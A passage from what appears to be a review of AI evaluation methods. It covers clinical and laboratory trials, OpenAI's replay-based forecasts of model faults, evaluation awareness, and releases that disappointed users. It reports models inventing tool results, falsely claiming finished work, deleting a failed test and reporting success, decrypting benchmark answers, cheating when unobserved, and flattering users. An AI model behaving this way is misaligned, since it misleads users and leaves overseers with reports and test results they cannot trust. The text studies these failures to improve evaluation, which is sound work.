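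The study also tested only one way of simulating patients, which is a bigger limit. A simulated patient who leaves out half the symptoms and then ignores good advice might match real people better. A developer would need data on how real people behave to build one, but might then be able to reuse the simulation for several models. The study also included only three models, too few to show whether simulations rank models correctly, which may be all a developer needs when choosing between two versions. It does show that a good score with a simulated patient is poor evidence that the public will get good advice.

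Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports on a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO outperformed generalist doctors on simulated cases. The system and the doctors had to ask questions and order tests, which is more realistic than reading a finished summary. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, against 47% for doctors. These large differences are good evidence of what the system can do, but they compare the system with doctors, and a hospital that buys it for its doctors needs to know how they do with it and without it. A simulated patient also doesn't forget to mention a symptom the way Bean's participants did.

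### A trial in working clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to use the clinics' electronic records with or without a language model. The model read the officers' notes as they wrote them and offered advice automatically, so the officers didn't have to decide what to ask it.

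The officers with the model kept better records, and an expert panel was more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the model lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

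The effect was small partly because few treatments failed in the first place, and many patients recover whatever the clinic does. Another reason is that officers often didn't follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and judged nearly 92% of its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of the cases.

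A small benefit could still be worthwhile because the model cost four cents per patient. The best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would mean about $8 in computing for each failure avoided, but the true number avoided could well be zero.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model's usefulness in biology is harder to predict from written tests because much of the work is physical. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, which suggested they might greatly help beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from mid-2025, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory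 to complete a set of tasks.

Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks after the fact, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with a real benefit, but a much smaller one than someone might expect from expert-level scores on written tests.

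### Do the findings outlast the models?

The main objection to this evidence is that it is out of date by the time it is published. Goh and colleagues tested doctors in late 2023 and published in October 2024. The Kenyan trial finished in July 2025, and its results appeared almost a year later. Models change a great deal in that time, as the rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows. The objection seems right about the size of the effects. The 19% slowdown METR measured is not a sound basis for predicting how a model from late 2026 will affect a developer's work, and METR does not use it that way.

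The usual reply is that the trials also identify mechanisms, such as what users tell the model, which of its suggestions they accept and who checks the work, and that these depend more on people than on the model. Some evidence supports this. Goh and colleagues can't say why their doctors gained so little, but the British public and the Kenyan officers both left good suggestions unused, despite being very different groups using different systems. The Kenyan system read the notes itself, so the officers didn't have to describe cases to it, but they still didn't use all of its good suggestions. In software, Demirer and colleagues found that each generation of tools raised releases less than commits. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, and the much more capable agents that followed raised both figures without closing the gap.

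He and colleagues came close to testing the reply directly. Three new Claude models came out during their study, two of them large advances according to reviewers and benchmarks. Developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of colleagues who didn't after any of the releases. Such a jump would be the obvious sign that better models quickly made their users more productive. But the test was weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release and the company's staff took up each new model gradually. It also couldn't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once.

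Demirer and colleagues, however, found that the effects on coding activity followed the timing of major model launches. Some of the mechanisms should also weaken as products improve. A model that asks good follow-up questions depends less on what the user thinks to mention, and an agent that tests its own work leaves less for a person to check. People may also become more willing to accept a model's suggestions as they come to trust it, which would help when the suggestions are right and hurt when they are wrong.

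If too few people will agree to work without AI, future trials may have to randomly assign participants to an older or a newer model instead. This wouldn't show how much AI helps overall, but recruiting would be easier, and the results would show whether the new model helps people more than the one they already have, which is what developers need to know at release.

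## Behaviour in tests compared with behaviour in production

Trials with people are slow, and a developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone could finish one. But a developer with an earlier model in service can take real conversations from its records, give the start of each to the unreleased model, and see how it replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and has used it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The results are also relevant to usefulness, because they show how accurately replayed conversations can predict a model's behaviour after release.

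### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The unreleased model writes a new reply, in conditions as close as possible to live service.
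3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A language model counts how often each known fault occurs, and this rate is the forecast. The researchers then freeze both the forecast and the grader's instructions.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

For example, if the new model invents a tool result in 200 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the forecast rate after release is 0.2% of replies.

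The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of fault, including disallowed content, such as harassment, and forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details first. The sample lacks much of the work that people pay for, because OpenAI left out business accounts, the Codex coding agent, other companies' products built on its models, and any conversation with an attached file.

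The forecast and the later measurement use the same grader. If the grader makes mistakes, the forecast may match the measurement even though both differ from the true rate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

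Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if a fault would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts.

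Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the six cases the hard prompts got wrong involved extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so they couldn't show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation still does better, with 9 out of 10 right compared with 7 out of 10 for the hard prompts. The simulation was also right in every case where the hard prompts were right.

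### A simpler forecast did about as well

A developer could also just assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This costs nothing, and for GPT-5.4 it was about as accurate overall as the simulation. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
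| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly, while using the old rate as the forecast would have missed it. But the simulation wrongly predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

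To compare the methods over all 20 faults, Williams and colleagues used a score called the negative log-likelihood:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies checked after release and K is the number of those replies with the fault. A lower score means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time.

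The average depends heavily on a few common faults. Leaving out just the false statements in the table's fourth row would put the simulation ahead of the old rates. But even a crude forecast would have a high correlation, because some faults are a hundred times more common than others in every model. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a logarithmic correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

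Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is useful when rates change. For eight of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only cases in which predicting no change turned out to be wrong. A developer doesn't know before release which cases those will be.

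The forecasts made before release showed no statistically significant advantage over either rival method. The team registered them on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, it corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods. The p-value for the comparison with the hard prompts was 0.13 for the first set, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation.

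The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage because the team forecast each fault's rate from them by fitting a line through data from only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual figure was 11.4.

### Rare and unfamiliar faults

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not turn up in a million simulated conversations. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke severe but rare failures.

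The automated audit is meant to find faults that nobody thought to track. Williams and colleagues ran it on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, and found that it would have revealed the problem before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about. Being able to detect a fault is also little evidence that its rate can be forecast, since this same fault later produced the study's largest error.

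### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying conversations with a model that was already in use.

Let r(X→Y) be the fault rate when model X replies to conversations that people had with model Y, and let r(X) be X's actual rate in production. For GPT-5.4, the forecast's error is

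r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, because the model and the simulation stay the same. The second measures how unrealistic the simulation is, because GPT-5.4 is replying to its own users in both cases. The two effects can cancel out. If old conversations doubled a rate and the simulation halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

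The largest forecast errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation alone therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed this problem.

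This is encouraging for the method because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the measurement covers only the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, two similar models in the same product. People might change their requests much more after a release that added a major new ability. Even while one model was in service, fault rates often varied more from week to week than between adjacent releases, although changes to the models' instructions during those weeks make the comparison less clear. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent conversations to reduce this error.

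### Simulating an agent's tools

Chat is fairly easy to replay, but an agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could also cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI's answer is to simulate the tools with another language model. It tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. The simulating model had access to what happened in the original session, so it could return the same result for the same command. It also had examples of real tool results, read-only access to network services and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could run commands in that copy if they didn't need outside systems.

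A grader based on GPT-5.4 tested the realism of the simulations by trying to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its fault rates were also close to those in actual use.

A stronger model might still recognise a simulation that looks real to GPT-5.4. A simulation can also look real but give wrong results. If the simulated tools reported that a program worked when it would have crashed, the session could look normal. The record of the original session also becomes less helpful when the new model takes a different approach. This may be a particular problem for forecasting usefulness, because a better model will sometimes succeed by doing something the old one never tried.

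### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the fault rates with those in production. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat identified which of two models had the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of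 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is a respectable result for conversations two or three years out of date. WildChat conversations even triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, although WildChat's users had never seen that fault. But around two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely tied to agents, such as inventing tool results. That multiple is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for a group of eight faults that includes those six, so a few extreme cases may account for much of it.

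Public records of agents at work are starting to appear. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, partly from the public dataset SWE-chat. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of the sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Researchers could try replaying such sessions with newer models, but to do it well they would need to rebuild each project's files.

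Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Their ranking nearly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations (a rank correlation of 0.97 for the 11 models in both rankings). They aren't sure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about behaviour in extreme situations, or both methods may mostly pick up common faults such as made-up facts. Because both rankings come from tests, their agreement doesn't by itself show that either matches what users experience.

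### When a model recognises a test

Another possible advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's detection that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score may be a poor guide to its behaviour in production.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For standard tests, which included capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench and the AIME, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

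Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These percentages measure what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, but not how often it thinks about the matter while working or whether doing so changes the result. The researchers therefore also searched its written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its work is overseen or judged. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones, 1.5% of AIME attempts and 29% of SWE-bench attempts. A second measure, of how much such reasoning affected the model's decisions, averaged 9.5 out of 100 on SWE-bench and 0.08 in real conversations.

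The problem also occurs outside safety tests, although it was much more common in them. A model that reasons about how its code will be graded may write code that suits the grader better than a user. In an extreme case, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model identified a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

A test can be unrepresentative of real use even if the model can't tell that it's a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this problem evaluation–deployment mismatch and distinguishes it from evaluation awareness. For example, a model may believe that a test asking it to design a company's security systems is a real task, but the result still may not carry over when a customer uses the model in a different security role.

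### Telling a model what the test is for

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compares how six models behave in tests and in production. It covers long agent tasks in which something calls for caution, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Success means responding to it appropriately, which isn't the same as completing the user's task.

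Test situations were matched with production decisions that depended on a comparable distinction. The matched situations may still have differed in difficulty or in how clear the right choice was, because this was not a replay, in which the model gets the same conversation up to the point where it replies.

All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in production. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that models will behave better when tested. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken view of the test's purpose. For instance, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would have heeded in production.

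An association like that could have other causes, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the agent. Its success rate rose substantially when they told it the correct objective, fell when they told it a wrong one, and didn't change significantly when they told it only that this was an evaluation. This is much better evidence that a model's idea of the objective affects its score, but it doesn't show that mistaken ideas about the objective account for the whole gap between tests and production.

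*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result for another model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line hardly changed the cheating rate of the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

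The two findings may be compatible. The line mentions a benchmark and suggests that it is about behaviour, which partly reveals the objective. The models and tasks also differed. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that had a flawed grader.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports the idea that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for. The paper examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, and found that its rate of going along with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it thought someone was testing its ability than when it thought someone was testing its limits.

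Evaluators therefore need to measure how recognising a test changes a model's choices, as well as how often models recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 on these grounds. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. According to cheema, the report gives little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

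Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in production directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses external validity (whether a result holds outside the test) and evaluation awareness as issues for the company's fixed sets of tests. OpenAI says that each of its methods falls short somewhere, and it uses these tests alongside monitoring, deployment simulation and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

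In an account of its work on long-running agents, OpenAI says that a test is most useful when its tasks match real deployment in kind and length. It built new tests from failures during internal use and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in production. This is some evidence that tests drawn from real use predict behaviour in production, although OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and other safeguards at the same time.

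### Forecasting usefulness by replay

All these studies concern misbehaviour. OpenAI suggests that deployment simulation could forecast "any deployment-time model property", which might include usefulness. Some of the faults OpenAI tracked make a model less useful. For example, when a model falsely claims to have finished a task, the user has to discover this and then do the work. But GPT-5.4 made such claims in about one reply in 390, and a model that never made them could still give mediocre help.

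Usefulness is harder to judge from a reply alone than faults are, because it depends on what happens next. Suppose a user asked an old model how to stop a spreadsheet from crashing, and its reply is on record, perhaps followed by "thanks, that fixed it". If the new model answers the same question with a different suggestion, the rest of the old conversation doesn't show whether that suggestion works, because nobody has tried it.

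A grader could judge which suggestion looks better, but it might be wrong about what would have worked on the user's computer. It might also reward replies that please people without helping them. This risk is known from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

The developer could have another model play the user and continue the conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more than one turn in early experiments, but they were counting faults in replies. Later turns matter for usefulness because that is when the user tries the advice, misunderstands it or gives up. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were a poor guide to real people, so a developer would have to check its simulated users against real ones first.

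Programming is a more promising place to start. A developer could take the code as it stood when someone made a request, have the new model complete the whole task and run the project's tests on the result. Maintainers could then compare a sample of patches from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one, since METR's review showed that patches can pass tests and still not be good enough.

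Testing a model only once on each task might give misleading results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Akata (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks while varying the instructions, the time limit, the model and other parts of the set-up. About 54% of the variation in results occurred between repeated runs of the same set-up. Averaging five attempts for each set-up would reduce that share to about 19%. The information given to the agent mattered more than the time limit or the size of the model, so a replay would also have to include whatever the original user supplied, such as the attached files that OpenAI left out of its chat study.

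Even a perfect forecast of success rates would leave out people's time. By the earlier time-saving formula, replacing an old model with a new one saves

(p_new − p_old)T − (c_new − c_old)

minutes per task, where T is the time by hand, p the success rate and c the time for instructing and checking. Suppose an hour-long task goes from a 50% to a 60% chance of success, which is worth six minutes. If the new model writes longer patches that take seven more minutes to check, the person loses a minute per task. A replay could estimate the change in p. To estimate the change in c, someone would have to time real people checking both models' work.

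The forecasts would also need to be much more precise. If a forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, a developer might expect a rare fault in 10 of 100,000 replies when it occurs in 15, which hardly matters. But for a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks, the same error would produce a forecast of 40% or 90%, which is too inaccurate for choosing between two similar models. Proportional errors might well be smaller for common outcomes, but OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4's most common fault was off by a factor of 2.5.

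In other ways usefulness would be easier to forecast than misbehaviour. Success is common, so a developer wouldn't need hundreds of thousands of replays. With 10,000 independent tasks and a success rate near 50%, chance would shift the measured rate by only about one percentage point either way. Both models would also get the same requests, so differences in task difficulty wouldn't skew the comparison.

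The requests in a replay come from people who had already decided that the old model was worth asking. Someone who learned that it couldn't read an architect's drawing would have stopped sending drawings. If the new model reads them well, the replay will contain few drawings to show this, and the forecast will be too low. Developers could add tasks that people have recently stopped bringing or never brought, but they would have to guess how common those tasks would become.

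To find out whether any of these methods work, a developer would have to record its forecast of how much more useful the new model will be, leave it unchanged, and check it against an A/B test after release. It should also compare the forecast with simpler ones, such as a prediction from the change in benchmark scores or the assumption that the new model is no more useful than the old one.

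## Releases that tested well and disappointed users

An A/B test can check a forecast of usefulness only if the outcome it records is related to usefulness. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Four days after the wider release began, the company was withdrawing it. Several other releases in 2025 and 2026 also tested well and then disappointed users, for different reasons.

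### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small changes that staff had first tested one at a time. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers and becomes more likely to write ones that score well on several reward signals. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

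OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of behaviour, and that the A/B test was also positive. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that impression alone, and it chose to release it.

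A *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives an account less favourable to OpenAI. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary, one version, which staff called HH, won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the *Times* is right, the testers did find the fault and managers failed to act on it.

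The update reached all users by 25 April. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the update endorsed harmful and delusional statements. Fortune (2025) reported that users flooded social media with examples. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

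OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w in the total, the flattering answer wins when

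0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which happens when w is above one third. Two changes that each move a fifth of the weight towards signals of this kind would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would tip the model into flattery.

The A/B test had a related weakness. Random assignment made the comparison between versions fair, but OpenAI compared them partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, and testing more users would have made it more precise without fixing this problem. A rating also records a reaction to a single answer. A person who gets warm approval for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up that day and lose money six months later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, acknowledges that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

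OpenAI promised to treat faults such as unreliability, deception or a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes run an early "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it.

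The rule on qualitative warnings helps less if testers often have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they do. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so a strict rule would block more than three good updates for every bad one. That might still be worthwhile if a block meant only another week of testing.

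### What happens when a model learns to sound warm

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused which effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) studied one such change by itself. Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that errors increased by 10 to 30 percentage points.

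The researchers rewrote language models' replies in real conversations with people to sound warmer, without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warmer models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, sometimes adding a personal remark or a mistaken belief.

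| What the user's message contained | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A remark showing deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A remark expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

The averages are mostly at or below the bottom of the 10-to-30 range, so its upper end must come from particular models and kinds of question. The average increases are still large for a change of tone. On plain questions, the error rate rose by an average of 60% relative to its starting level.

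Two further checks support warmth as the likely cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so extra training alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

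On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except for one small model that lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only those two tests would have noticed little. But the warm models' error rates were 8.6 points higher on the medical questions and 4.9 points higher on the trivia questions, and both sets of questions also came from widely used benchmarks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers can choose the wrong benchmarks than that benchmarks in general can't detect such a fault. It also doesn't show that the April update made GPT-4o less accurate, because the experiment used rewritten replies, while OpenAI used user ratings.

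### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A release can also disappoint users when the model itself is fine. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and often changes the software that serves it. It tests these changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them first to a small "canary" group of users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that got past these checks in August 2025.

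From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse. The problem affected 0.8% of requests at first. It grew much bigger on 29 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

The other two faults concerned how Claude picks its next token, a word or piece of a word, from the most probable candidates. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The other, in a compiler for Google's chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until Anthropic removed the workaround,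 thinking it had fixed the underlying problem.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late that month. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result counts the recovery as a success, even though the user had to wait for it.

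The first fault's low rate also helps explain why tests would miss it. At a rate of 0.8%, misdirected requests could lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, while chance alone moves a score on 500 tasks by about 3.5 points either way. But if requests are independent, someone who sends 45 at that rate has about a 30% chance that at least one is misdirected. About 30% of Claude Code users did have at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

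Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search for the faults, since they limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported. The company fixed the routing on 4 September, and between 2 and 12 September it reversed the changes that had caused the other faults. It also built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. Earlier tests of the model could have been accurate and still missed a fault that arose months later in the machines that ran it.

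### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring, this time in the harness of its programming agent, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that power users were cancelling subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

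On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and was much faster. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default, and on 7 April the company restored the higher setting.

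The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that starts fresh in a container would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

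On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new instruction to keep its messages short, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If two versions each succeed about 80% of the time, distinguishing a three-point gap from chance takes roughly 1,400 independent attempts with each. Checking many evaluations can also turn up a drop like this by chance, but this one appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes that explanation less likely.

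None of the three changes affected the API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models. An outside tester who ran a benchmark through the API in early April would have missed the problems Claude Code's customers were having. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use exactly the version the public gets. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release changes more gradually if they might make the model less capable.

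Anthropic's account may not be complete. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, who made the AMD complaint, analysed 6,852 of her sessions and dated the decline to February. The earliest change Anthropic identified was in March. One user's logs could be misleading because her tasks may also have changed, but the mismatch in dates leaves some of her complaint unexplained.

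### A different Llama 4

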